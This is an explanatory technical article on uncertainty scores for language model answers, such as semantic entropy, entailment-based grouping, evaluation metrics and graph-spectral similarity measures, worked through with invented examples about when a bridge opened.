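# Uncertainty in language model answers: semantic similarity and directed entailment graphs

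## Sampling several answers and comparing their meaning

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its wrong answers to factual questions are as fluent as its right ones. Uncertainty estimation is used to tell the two apart without access to the correct answer. Each question gets an uncertainty score, which should be higher when the model's answer is more likely to be wrong. A program can use this score to withhold doubtful answers or send them to a person to check.

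Many of the methods sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they differ in meaning. Most compare answers symmetrically, by checking whether two answers mean the same thing or measuring how similar they are. But one answer can also be more specific than another. "In 1926" implies "in the 1920s", but not vice versa. Since 2024, several research groups have proposed scores that preserve the direction of implication, usually by representing the answers as a graph with an arrow from each answer to every answer it implies. It is not at all obvious that the arrows help to find wrong answers, and finding out requires examining the parts of each score separately.

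### One meaning, many wordings

At every step, a language model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens the model produced. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) explain in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this is an imperfect measure of confidence because it applies to a particular string of words, and many strings can express the same meaning.

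Their example is the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The usual measure of spread is entropy, which is calculated by multiplying each probability by its logarithm, adding the results and changing the sign. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, it is 0.94 here. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy is still 0.94 because the three probabilities haven't changed, even though nine tenths of the probability is now on Paris. The idea behind semantic entropy is to add the probabilities of answers with the same meaning before calculating the entropy. This gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

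An answer's probability also depends on its length. Each additional token multiplies the probability by a factor below one, so a long wording gets a lower probability than a short wording of the same answer. One can correct for this by dividing the log probability by the number of tokens, but that amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which Kuhn and colleagues think is only sometimes true.

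Language models usually word the same answer in more than one way when sampled repeatedly. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) drew 20 answers to each of 3,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, using three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 59% and 67% of the questions produced answers that shared a meaning but differed in wording. The amount of variation in wording was only weakly related to whether the answer was right, so counting it as uncertainty adds mostly noise to a score.

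### Asking again

A model can draw its next token at random according to the probabilities instead of always picking the most probable one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable tokens. Because of this randomness, the model may give a different answer when asked the same question again. The answers that one model gives to one question this way form an answer set, and the spread of meaning within the set serves as the sign of uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 answers are often enough.

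This method is meant to detect confabulations, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* as answers that are arbitrary as well as incorrect. If a model has no basis for a date but gives one anyway, it will probably give a different date next time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* gives a common explanation for why models answer anyway, which is that training rewards a fluent answer more than a well-judged refusal.

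Disagreement between sampled answers is good evidence of error, since two incompatible answers cannot both be right. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the answers are correct. Liang and colleagues show a mathematics question on which a very small model's sampled answers agree but are all wrong. Any score based only on differences between answers will indicate that the model is certain.

The scores a person can compute depend on what the model provides. A white-box method needs the token probabilities, which a company that sells access to a model may not supply. A black-box method needs only the text of the answers, so it can count how many of 20 answers name Paris but cannot add up the probabilities of those answers. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses "white-box" for any model that exposes token probabilities, while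 Liang and colleagues call this gray-box access and reserve "white-box" for methods that use the model's internal states. For comparing answers, the relevant distinction is between probabilities and text, so "white-box" below means that a method needs token probabilities.

### Entailment and the classifier that estimates it

Entailment can be used to test whether two answers mean the same thing and whether one says more than the other. Answer A entails answer B if, given the question, B must be true whenever A is true. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo, 2026) gives the example "A blonde woman is walking", which entails "A person is walking". The second sentence does not entail the first, since the person may be a man. Researchers label this reversed pair neutral because the truth of one text leaves open whether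 the other is true. The remaining label is contradiction, for two texts that cannot both be true.

Two answers mean the same thing when each entails the other, which is the definition Kuhn and colleagues use. If answer A entails answer B but B does not entail A, the entailment is one-way, and A is usually more specific.

The neutral label came into use with large annotated collections of sentence pairs, according to Torres-Moreno and colleagues; earlier shared tasks required only a judgment of whether entailment held. The label covers different relationships between answers. "In the 1920s" followed by "in 1926" is neutral because the second answer is narrower. "In 1926" followed by "in May" is neutral because the two answers concern different parts of a date. Only reversing the pairs distinguishes these cases, because "in 1926" entails "in the 1920s", whereas "in May" followed by "in 1926"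 is still neutral.

A natural language inference model, or NLI model, estimates these labels automatically. It is a classifier, much smaller than the language model that wrote the answers, and its input is an ordered pair of texts, the premise and the hypothesis. For each pair it outputs three raw scores, called logits, one per label. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: raise the number e to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the sum of all three. The results are positive and add up to one. Take some invented logits for the two orders of the same pair:

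| Premise, then hypothesis | Logits for entailment, neutral, contradiction | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| "in 1926", then "in the 1920s" | 3, 1, −1 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |
| "in the 1920s", then "in 1926" | −1, 2, 0 | 0.042, 0.844, 0.114 |

The three powers in the top row are 20.09, 2.72 and 0.37. They sum to 23.17, and 20.09 divided by 23.17 is 0.867. The bottom row needs a separate run of the classifier because the first result doesn't determine the second. Three answers make six ordered pairs and 20 answers make 380, but the classifier is small enough that sampling the answers still takes more compute than comparing them.

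Liang and colleagues describe the output as "graded and directional", and a method can keep or discard either property. It can take the most probable label and discard its probability, or it can use the probability of entailment as a measure of similarity, as several methods in Xia and colleagues' survey do.

A short answer such as "Paris" is not a statement, so it does not entail "The capital of France is Paris" unless it is read as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" Kuhn and colleagues therefore join the question to each answer before giving the pair to the classifier. With the bridge question used below, the premise would be "When did the bridge open? in 1926" and the hypothesis "When did the bridge open? in the 1920s". Adding the question also creates contradictions that the short answers lack on their own. For example, "in 1926" and "in 1929" conflict only when both are supposed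 to date the same opening.

### Two answer sets about a bridge

Suppose someone asks a model "When did the bridge open?" three times. The bridge is imaginary, and so are these two possible answer sets, drawn with an arrow wherever one answer entails another:

```
Set 1:   in 1926  →  in the 1920s     ←  in 1929

Set 2:   in 1926  ←  on 14 May 1926   →  in May
```

In Set 1, "in 1926" and "in 1929" each entail "in the 1920s" and contradict each other in both orders. The label from "in the 1920s" to either year is neutral. At least one of the three answers is false, whatever the real date was.

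The answers in Set 2 do not conflict, because all three are true if the bridge opened on 14 May 1926. The full date entails both the year and the month, and the four ordered pairs without an arrow are all neutral.

A real classifier would return fractions for these pairs and occasionally a wrong label. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume every entailment probability is exactly 1 where there is an arrow and exactly 0 between two different answers where there is none. Any difference in how two scores treat the sets then comes from the scores themselves. We expect a score meant to warn of errors to be higher for Set 1 than for Set 2, but only typically, because the three compatible answers in Set 2 could all be wrong.

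### Measuring whether a score works

Two invented sets can show how a score behaves, but whether it predicts mistakes takes many questions whose answers someone has marked right or wrong. Here are five answers to five different questions, each with an uncertainty score between 0 and 1:

| Answer | Uncertainty score | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | right |
| B | 0.2 | right |
| C | 0.4 | wrong |
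| D | 0.6 | right |
| E | 0.9 | wrong |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold for accepting an answer changes. Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. The score orders five of them correctly and fails on C and D, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ordering gives 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show how often the model is right or how likely an answer with a score of 0.4 is to be wrong.

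AUARC, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, is closer to how people would use a score. It is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the most uncertain ones are rejected one at a time. With all five answers, the accuracy is 3/5. It rises to 3/4 without E and falls to 2/3 without D as well. Only right answers remain after the next rejection, so the last two accuracies are both 1. The average is 0.80. Even a perfect ordering would reach only 0.87, because two of the five answers are wrong and the average always includes the initial accuracy of 3/5.

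AUARC therefore depends on the quality of the model as well as the quality of the score. In Xia and colleagues' results on German-to-English translation, a score based on the average token probability had an AUROC of 0.479, slightly worse than guessing, but an AUARC of 0.789. On writing email subject lines, all 12 of their methods had an AUROC above 0.479, but none had an AUARC above 0.439, because the model was much worse at this task. AUARC can be used to compare scores on the same answers, but it is a poor way to compare them across different tasks or models.

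The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. It needs a confidence between 0 and 1, which we define here as one minus the uncertainty score. We sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. With two bins split at 0.5, the confident bin holds A, B and C, with an average confidence of 0.77 and an accuracy of 0.67. The other bin holds D and E, with an average confidence of 0.25 and an accuracy of 0.5. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.25, so the ECE is 0.16. With ten bins, each answer has its own bin and the ECE is 0.32, so an ECE means little unless we know which bins were used.

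A low ECE also does not show that a score ranks answers well. If all five answers get a confidence of 0.6, which is the model's overall accuracy, the ECE is zero, but the score no longer distinguishes between answers. Liang and colleagues make this point in general form. Conversely, dividing the five uncertainty scores by ten keeps their order, so AUROC and AUARC do not change, but the average confidence rises to 0.96 against an accuracy of 0.6 and the ECE rises to 0.36. Many scores built from answer sets are not probabilities to begin with. The entropy of three equally likely meanings, for instance, is 1.10. This may be part of the reason why 81 of the 146 papers on predicting correctness in Liang and colleagues' survey report only ranking measures such as AUROC and AUARC, which show how well a score sorts answers but not what a particular value of it means.

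The evidence that comparing meanings helps rank answers is good but patchy. Xia and colleagues generated one answer per question for marking and 20 more for the scores that need samples, all from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024. On TriviaQA, the average entailment probability among the samples had the best AUROC of the 12 methods, and average token probability had one of the worst. Varied wording cannot fully explain the poor result for average token probability, because that score also did little better than guessing on two multiple-choice tests, where the options largely fix the wording. The entailment score also uses 20 samples while average token probability uses one answer, so some of the advantage may come from the additional sampling.

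Black-box methods seem to lose little by not using token probabilities. Liang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict correctness from how 20 sampled answers grouped by meaning. With one of their models, it reached an AUROC of 0.871 on TriviaQA, and adding token probabilities raised that to 0.884. Unlike the usual scores, this classifier was trained on answers marked for correctness, so its results show how much information is available rather than how much a given score will extract.

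The ranking reversed on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which the best models of 2024 did poorly. Rejecting more of the answers that the entailment score marked as uncertain did not improve accuracy, and asking the model to rate its own answer worked better. Xia and colleagues suspect that such scores stop working when the model lacks too much of the knowledge it needs, and they ask whether current benchmarks adequately test uncertainty scores.

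## Semantic entropy: grouping answers that entail each other

Most scores that compare answers by meaning either build on semantic entropy or use it as a baseline. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues, who include all three original authors, changed the formula and tested it on newer models. Both versions group sampled answers by entailment and then compute the entropy over the groups. The usual rule puts two answers in the same group only if each entails the other. Entailment is not used after the groups are formed.

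### Forming the groups

Both teams sampled ten answers per question in their main experiments. They also generated one more answer, using a method that stays close to the model's most probable answer, and marked that one right or wrong. The score therefore measures how much the model's answers to a question vary, while the mark applies to an answer that isn't among the ten sampled.

The grouping procedure is greedy, meaning that it places each answer once and never moves it:

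1. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
2. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of an existing group, running the NLI model on the pair in both orders.
3. If both runs give the label "entailment", add the answer to that group. If not, try the next group.
4. If no group matches, start a new one with this answer.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every answer has a group.

Comparing an answer with only one member of each group saves many comparisons. Ten answers need nine comparisons if they all mean the same thing, and 45 if they all differ. The shortcut relies on sameness of meaning being transitive, so if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. A classifier's labels aren't always transitive. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the groups might therefore depend on the order of the comparisons, though they report that the cases they inspected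 were usually clear cut.

Their classifier was DeBERTa-large, an NLI model trained on a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5 instead, prompting it to reply with one of the three labels. In both cases the method uses only the label, so an entailment probability of 0.51 has the same effect as one of 0.99, because entailment is the most probable label either way.

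### From groups to a number

Write p(c) for the probability that the model's answer falls in group c. Semantic entropy is then

```
SE = − Σ p(c) ln p(c)
```

with the sum running over all groups. In principle p(c) is the total probability of every wording with that meaning, but nobody can list every wording. Farquhar and colleagues add the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and divide by the total for all groups, so that the estimates sum to one. The division matters because they correct each answer's probability for length, and corrected probabilities can add up to more than one.

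Discrete semantic entropy doesn't use token probabilities. It sets p(c) to the share of sampled answers in group c. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.80. With ten answers, the entropy ranges from 0, when all of them share a meaning, to ln 10, or 2.30, when no two do. This version works for black-box models, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it detects errors about as well as the version that uses token probabilities.

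### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested the score on OPT, a family of open models from 2022, with up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, which the model had to answer from memory, and about 8,000 from CoQA, which come with a passage containing the answer. An answer counted as right if the words it shared, in order, with the reference answer exceeded a fixed threshold. With the largest model they found:

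| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | 50.6% | 82.3% |
| Average number of groups when the answer was right | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average number of groups when the answer was wrong | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC of entropy without grouping, corrected for length | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUROC of the number of groups alone | 0.79 | 0.66 |

When a model answers a question wrongly, its sampled answers tend to have more distinct meanings, and on TriviaQA counting the groups alone achieves most of semantic entropy's performance. But grouping improves the results by only about 0.03 on TriviaQA and 0.01 on CoQA, and the improvement depends on the temperature. Both kinds of entropy worked best at 0.5, where the samples varied but still mostly made sense. At high temperatures, many of the CoQA answers were nonsense that the classifier could not group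 reliably, and entropy without grouping did better.

Farquhar and colleagues found a much larger improvement. They asked six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters for one-sentence answers to questions from five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and mathematical word problems. Each dataset contributed 400 test questions, and GPT-4 compared the answers with reference answers. Over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal state.

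The longer answers probably explain part of the difference between the two studies. A sentence can be reworded in far more ways than a name or a date, so the grouping has more irrelevant variation to remove. But the models and the formula also changed, so the comparison can't confirm this. The results also don't show that semantic entropy would keep its lead today. Asking the model about its own answer seemed to work better as the models got larger, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that this method might become more competitive with very capable models.

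### The bridge answers under the strict rule

In Set 1 ("in 1926", "in the 1920s", "in 1929") and Set 2 ("in 1926", "on 14 May 1926", "in May"), all the entailments are one-way. Each answer therefore forms its own group with a share of one third, and both sets have a semantic entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10.

That is the highest score three answers can get. The strict rule gives the same score to a set that contains a contradiction, a set whose answers could all be true together, and a set of three unrelated years.

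Farquhar and colleagues report a real case of this. They asked a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The answer they assessed was "1 October 1998". Of the three samples they show, two gave the same full date and one gave only the year. The strict rule separated the year from the date, and the resulting score marked the answer as a probable confabulation, although the samples don't contradict each other. On those three samples alone, the discrete score would be 0.64 instead of 0. They attribute this to overly sensitive grouping and note that whether a day and a year count as different answers depends on context.

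### A looser rule

Farquhar and colleagues used a more permissive rule in another experiment in the same paper. They had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, they generated six questions that it might answer and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. They then calculated the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim for each question, and averaged the six results to get the claim's score.

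Here they went back to DeBERTa to compare answers. DeBERTa misses some entailments that GPT-3.5 detects, so they put two answers in the same group if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule also merges answers that differ only in precision. It would put the BSkyB answers in one group and lower their score to 0, which seems right.

It works less well on the bridge answers, because one-way entailment without contradiction is not transitive in the way that sameness of meaning is. "In 1926" fits with "in the 1920s", and "in the 1920s" fits with "in 1929", but the two years conflict. Comparing each new answer with only the first member of a group is then no longer safe, and the result depends on which answer happens to come first:

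| Set | First answer | Groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in the 1920s | all three together | 0 |
| 1 | in 1926 | in 1926, in the 1920s / in 1929 | 0.64 |
| 1 | in 1929 | in 1929, in the 1920s / in 1926 | 0.64 |
| 2 | on 14 May 1926 | all three together | 0 |
| 2 | in 1926 | in 1926, on 14 May 1926 / in May | 0.64 |
| 2 | in May | in May, on 14 May 1926 / in 1926 | 0.64 |

If the decade comes first in Set 1, both years join its group, so two contradictory answers end up in a group that is supposed to have one meaning. The score then indicates complete certainty, even though at least one answer must be false. Since the samples arrive in random order, this happens a third of the time. If Set 2 also begins with "in 1926", its compatible answers even score as more uncertain than the answers in Set 1.

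Comparing each new answer with every member of a group would remove this dependence on order. Both sets would then always split into a pair and a single answer, and score 0.64. They would still be tied because the entropy formula uses only the sizes of the groups, even though the single answer contradicts a member of the pair in Set 1 and is only neutral towards one in Set 2. The looser rule therefore changes both scores but does not distinguish between the sets.

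### An average over the wrong things

The formula of 2023 was not the one given above. Kuhn and colleagues estimated semantic entropy by taking the logarithm of each group's probability and averaging over the k groups they had found:

```
SE ≈ − (1/k) Σ ln p(c)
```

They called this an unbiased estimate. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) object in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* that this would be correct only if the groups in the average were drawn at random, with more probable groups drawn more often. Each group enters the average exactly once, however probable it is.

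The error can be large. With the probabilities from the Paris example, 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, the semantic entropy is 0.33, but the formula gives 1.20. For an even split between two cities, the formula gives the correct value, 0.69. It therefore gives the nine-to-one split a higher uncertainty than the even split, although the nine-to-one split is less uncertain. For any fixed number of groups, the formula's plain average is lowest when all groups are equally probable, which is where entropy is highest.

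We can sample a group with the right probability by sampling an answer at random and looking up its group. Averaging over the ten answers instead of the distinct groups would therefore have repaired the averaging formula, apart from errors in the group probabilities. Aichberger and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the formula is unusable because one can sample answers but not groups. Their own remedy is to weight each group by its probability, as the formula of Farquhar and colleagues also does.

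They compared the two estimates on the same OPT models, with ten answers per question. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the corrected estimate raised the AUROC from 0.745 to 0.767 on CoQA and from 0.817 to 0.831 on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, a set of about 800 questions that invite common misconceptions, the AUROC rose from 0.438, worse than guessing, to 0.864. This last gain may be unreliable. An answer counted as right only if its word overlap with a true reference exceeded its overlap with a false one by a wide margin. Probably few answers met this standard, and an AUROC that depends on a few right answers is unstable.

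The faulty formula probably did so well on the other two datasets partly because the original program did not rescale the group probabilities to add up to one. The score therefore also rose whenever all the sampled answers were improbable, which is itself a sign of uncertainty.

"Semantic entropy" in a table of results can refer to different versions of the score, so it helps to check which one was used. LM-Polygraph's *lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy module*, part of a software library of uncertainty scores, offers a "mean" estimate, credited to the 2023 paper, and a "direct" estimate, credited to Aichberger and colleagues. In the library's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*, the "mean" option looks up the group of each sampled answer before averaging, so it appears to average over answers, unlike the formula printed in 2023. Users can also choose between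 probabilities and counts, and can include each distinct wording only once when adding probabilities.

Aichberger and colleagues also divide a model's total uncertainty into two terms. Semantic entropy is the first term, the entropy of the model's own distribution over meanings. It leaves out the second, which measures how far that distribution lies from those of other models that fit the training data about equally well. Only the second term could reveal an error that the model repeats in every answer, and it is very hard to estimate for a model with billions of parameters.

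### Meanings that did not turn up

With ten sampled answers, the discrete score cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30, because ten answers can have at most ten meanings. If a model were equally likely to give any of 50 years for the opening of the bridge, the true entropy would be ln 50, or 3.91. In milder cases, the sample still usually misses some of the rarer meanings, so the shares of the meanings it contains are too large and the entropy is too low.

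An error of this kind can change the ranking of answers because its size varies between questions. It is largest for questions with many improbable meanings, and even two questions with the same observed groups can differ in how much the sample missed.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species live in an area from the animals they catch. Meanings seen only once suggest that there are others not seen at all. Suppose ten answers about the bridge give 1926 six times, 1929 twice, and 1924 and 1931 once each. Two of the ten answers have a meaning that no other answer shares, so the Good–Turing estimate of coverage, the share of the total probability that belongs to meanings already seen, is one minus two tenths, or 0.8.

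Dividing the four observed meanings by 0.8 gives an estimate of five meanings in total. This treats a share of the probability as if it were a share of the meanings, which is exact only if all meanings are equally probable. When many meanings are rare, the estimate tends to be too low.

The Chao–Shen estimate uses coverage to correct the entropy. It first multiplies the observed shares by the coverage, 0.8, leaving some probability for unseen meanings. The shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.48, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08. It then divides each meaning's contribution to the entropy by the chance that ten answers would include that meaning. For 1926 this chance is almost 1, so its contribution barely changes. For 1924 it is 0.57, so the contribution nearly doubles and makes up for other rare meanings that the sample missed. The entropy rises from 1.09 to 1.42.

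Neither correction works for the two bridge sets. Under the strict rule, none of the three answers shares a meaning with another, so the estimated coverage is zero and the estimated number of meanings is undefined. To handle this case, McCabe and colleagues calculate a different count from the graded entailment probabilities between answers. Their hybrid estimate is the larger of the two counts when both exist, and the graded count when no two answers share a meaning. They then use the hybrid count in the Chao–Shen formula in place of the Good–Turing coverage.

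They tested this on five open models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Since nobody knows a model's true semantic entropy, they compared the estimates from ten answers with the white-box estimate from 100. The hybrid estimate had the smallest average squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. On the life-science questions of BioASQ, the error fell from between 1.64 and 2.04 to between 0.69 and 0.83, depending on the model. The estimate from 100 answers will also miss some meanings, so the estimates from ten may fall somewhat further short of the true entropy than these errors suggest.

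*Semantic Uncertainty* claimed an unbiased estimate, but *SENECA* (2026) notes that no unbiased estimator exists for discrete entropy in general. *SENECA* proposes another correction for small samples, but its estimator is also biased, and an older method may be preferable when a sample already covers the possible meanings well. Grouping errors can also raise the score. McCabe and colleagues point out that a classifier that separates answers over trivial differences in wording creates extra groups and increases the entropy, so the complete procedure does not necessarily underestimate it.

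Aichberger and colleagues search for the missing meanings directly. They generate one answer and use the NLI model to find the word whose replacement would change its meaning most. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" changes little, but replacing "Einstein" changes the claim. They substitute a word to which the language model assigns a reasonably high probability, then have the model generate the rest of the sentence again. Answers found this way are too diverse to count equally, so they weight each one by the probability of the substituted word. This weighting depends on an assumption about which word the procedure would replace, which they call strong.

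Finding more of the possible meanings does not always make errors easier to detect. On CoQA, the search found 74% more groups in ten answers than ordinary sampling did, but the AUROC hardly changed with the 30-billion-parameter model (from 0.767 to 0.768) and fell slightly with the 6.7-billion-parameter model. The AUROC rose from 0.831 to 0.840 on TriviaQA, and by more on TruthfulQA.

McCabe and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They compared scores on every combination of model and dataset and combined the outcomes into a rating, as chess ratings do with games. Their corrected entropy ranked above every other estimate of semantic entropy, including the white-box one. Three other scores ranked higher still: the hybrid count of meanings, the graded count on its own, and kernel language entropy, a generalisation of semantic entropy that works with degrees of similarity. The differences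 between these three were too small to show which was best.

A simple count of meanings can therefore predict errors better than a careful estimate of their entropy, which is surprising given how poorly the number of groups did on CoQA in 2023. However, all three leading scores use graded similarity between answers, while the entropy estimates start from fixed groups, so the advantage may well come from keeping the degrees of entailment and have little to do with counting. None of these scores measures error directly. High entropy is no reason for concern when a question has hundreds of acceptable answers, such as a request to name any member of a large category.

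### Predicting the entropy from hidden states

Sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one. Semantic entropy probes avoid most of this extra computation. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. To train one, researchers sample answers to many questions, calculate the semantic entropy for each question, and fit the classifier to predict from the hidden states whether that entropy is high. Training doesn't require answers marked right or wrong, and the trained probe can score a new question without sampling multiple answers.

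Probes need access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. It is also uncertain how well a probe works on questions unlike those it was trained on. McCabe and colleagues mention analyses in which signals of truthfulness in hidden states generalised poorly. The hidden-state classifier that Farquhar and colleagues used for comparison also got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, though it predicted correctness rather than entropy, so the result may not carry over to probes. A probe trained on scores from strict two-way grouping would presumably learn to flag questions like the one about BSkyB, where the model's answers differ only in precision.

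## Graded similarity: matrices, graph spectra and kernels

Strict grouping counts every pair of answers as either the same in meaning or different, but some pairs fall in between. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) gives the example of a question about which city had Zeus as its patron god. The answers "Olympia" and "Greece" don't mean the same thing, but they aren't completely different either. A similarity matrix can record how alike such answers are. It has a row and a column for each answer, and each cell contains a number between 0 and 1 for the similarity of two answers. An uncertainty score then summarises the matrix.

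A score of this kind combines a similarity measure, which fills the matrix, with a formula that turns the matrix into one number, and the two can be chosen separately. Lin and colleagues tried three measures with three formulas. Their scores use only the text of the answers, so they work for black-box models.

### Three ways to fill the matrix

The simplest measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "In 1926" and "in 1929" share one word out of three, which gives 0.33. "In 1926" and "in the 1920s" share one out of four, which gives 0.25. The two contradictory answers are therefore the most similar pair in Set 1. Jaccard similarity also ignores word order and can stay high when a "not" reverses a sentence's meaning.

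The second measure is the NLI model's probability of entailment. This depends on which answer comes first, so Lin and colleagues average the probabilities for the two orders. In our idealised example, "in 1926" entails "in the 1920s" with probability 1 and the reverse has probability 0, so the pair gets a similarity of 0.5.

The third measure is one minus the probability of contradiction, again averaged over both orders. A neutral pair then counts as fully similar, because neither answer rules out the other. The two entailment-classifier measures give these matrices for the bridge answers:

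```
                     Averaged entailment    One minus contradiction

Set 1
in 1926               1     0.5   0          1     1     0
in the 1920s          0.5   1     0.5        1     1     1
in 1929               0     0.5   1          0     1     1

Set 2
in 1926               1     0.5   0          1     1     1
on 14 May 1926        0.5   1     0.5        1     1     1
in May                0     0.5   1          1     1     1
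```

With averaged entailment, the two sets have the same matrix, so no formula that uses only this matrix can distinguish them. With contradiction, the matrices differ in the cells that compare the first and last answers, which conflict in Set 1 but not in Set 2.

### Counting meanings with eigenvalues

The first formula gives a graded version of the number of groups. It treats the answers as the nodes of a graph and the similarities as the weights of the edges between them. The degree of an answer is the sum of its row in the matrix, including the 1 for its similarity to itself. If W is the similarity matrix, D a matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I the identity matrix, then the normalised graph Laplacian is

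```
L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)
```

The symmetric normalized graph Laplacian is the identity matrix minus the similarity matrix, after each similarity is divided by the square root of the product of the two answers' degrees.

Multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix gives another list. If the result is the original list multiplied by a constant, the list is an eigenvector and the constant is its eigenvalue. The Laplacian of m answers has m eigenvalues. If every similarity is either 0 or 1, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces in the graph. When the answers divide cleanly into groups by meaning, this is also the number of meanings.

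Fractional similarities usually connect all the answers at least weakly, so only one eigenvalue is exactly zero. But if the graph almost falls into three pieces, two more eigenvalues will be close to zero. Lin and colleagues therefore let each eigenvalue λ count as a fraction of a meaning:

```
U = Σ max(0, 1 − λ)
```

An eigenvalue of 0 adds 1 to the count of meanings, and an eigenvalue of 0.3 adds 0.7. Eigenvalues of 1 or more add nothing, because only the smallest eigenvalues carry much information about groups.

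If n answers are identical, every similarity is 1 and every degree is n. L is then the identity matrix minus a matrix with 1/n in every cell. It has one eigenvalue of 0 and n − 1 eigenvalues of 1, so the score is 1. If the answers are completely unrelated, W is the identity matrix and every degree is 1. L then contains only zeros, so all n eigenvalues are 0 and the score is n.

When no eigenvalue exceeds 1, the score simplifies to the sum of one divided by each answer's degree, because the eigenvalues of a matrix always add up to the sum of its diagonal. An answer that resembles no other adds 1 to the score, and each of five identical answers adds 1/5.

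With averaged entailment, the degrees in both bridge sets are 1.5, 2 and 1.5. The eigenvalues are 0, 1/3 and 5/6. The score is 1/1.5 + 1/2 + 1/1.5 = 1.83, so each set counts as slightly fewer than two meanings.

With the contradiction measure, the degrees in Set 1 are 2, 3 and 2, and the eigenvalues are 0, 1/2 and 7/6. The last eigenvalue adds nothing, so the score is 1.5. In Set 2 every similarity is 1, so the score is 1.0. A symmetric score can therefore correctly give the contradictory set a higher value than the compatible one without using the direction of entailment.

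Jaccard similarity gets the order wrong. It gives 1.93 for Set 1 and 2.02 for Set 2, because "on 14 May 1926" shares few words with the answers it entails.

Real answers produce less tidy matrices. Lin and colleagues show ten answers to a question about which group Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters were in. The answers have between two and three meanings and score slightly above 2. Another ten answers, about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier, vary more and score almost 6.

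### Degree and eccentricity

The degree score is one minus the average of all the cells in the matrix, which is roughly the average distance between two answers. Computing it requires no eigenvalues. With averaged entailment, the cells of either bridge matrix add up to 5 out of a possible 9, so the score is 0.44. With contradiction, Set 1 scores 0.22 and Set 2 scores 0.

Unlike the eigenvalue score, the degree score depends on how many answers share each meaning. Suppose nine answers are Paris and one is London. The eigenvalue score is 2 because there are two meanings, and it would also be 2 for an even split. The degree score is 0.18 for the nine-to-one split and 0.50 for an even split.

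Degrees can also measure confidence in individual answers. Lin and colleagues distinguish this confidence from uncertainty, which belongs to a question. An answer's confidence is its degree divided by the number of answers, on the assumption that an answer resembling many others is more likely to be right. In Set 1, the decade gets 0.67 and each year gets 0.5. In Set 2, the full date gets 0.67, although it cannot be more probable than the year it entails.

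Eccentricity represents each answer as a point. The point's coordinates are the answer's entries in the k eigenvectors of the Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues, which places similar answers close together. An answer's confidence is the negative of its distance from the centre of all the points. The score for the whole question is the square root of the sum of the squared distances.

Because the eigenvectors have length one and are perpendicular, this total always lies between √(k − 1) and √k. If k were the same for every question, the total would hardly vary between hard questions and easy ones. Nearly all of its information therefore comes from how k depends on the eigenvalues. The distances of individual answers don't have this limitation.

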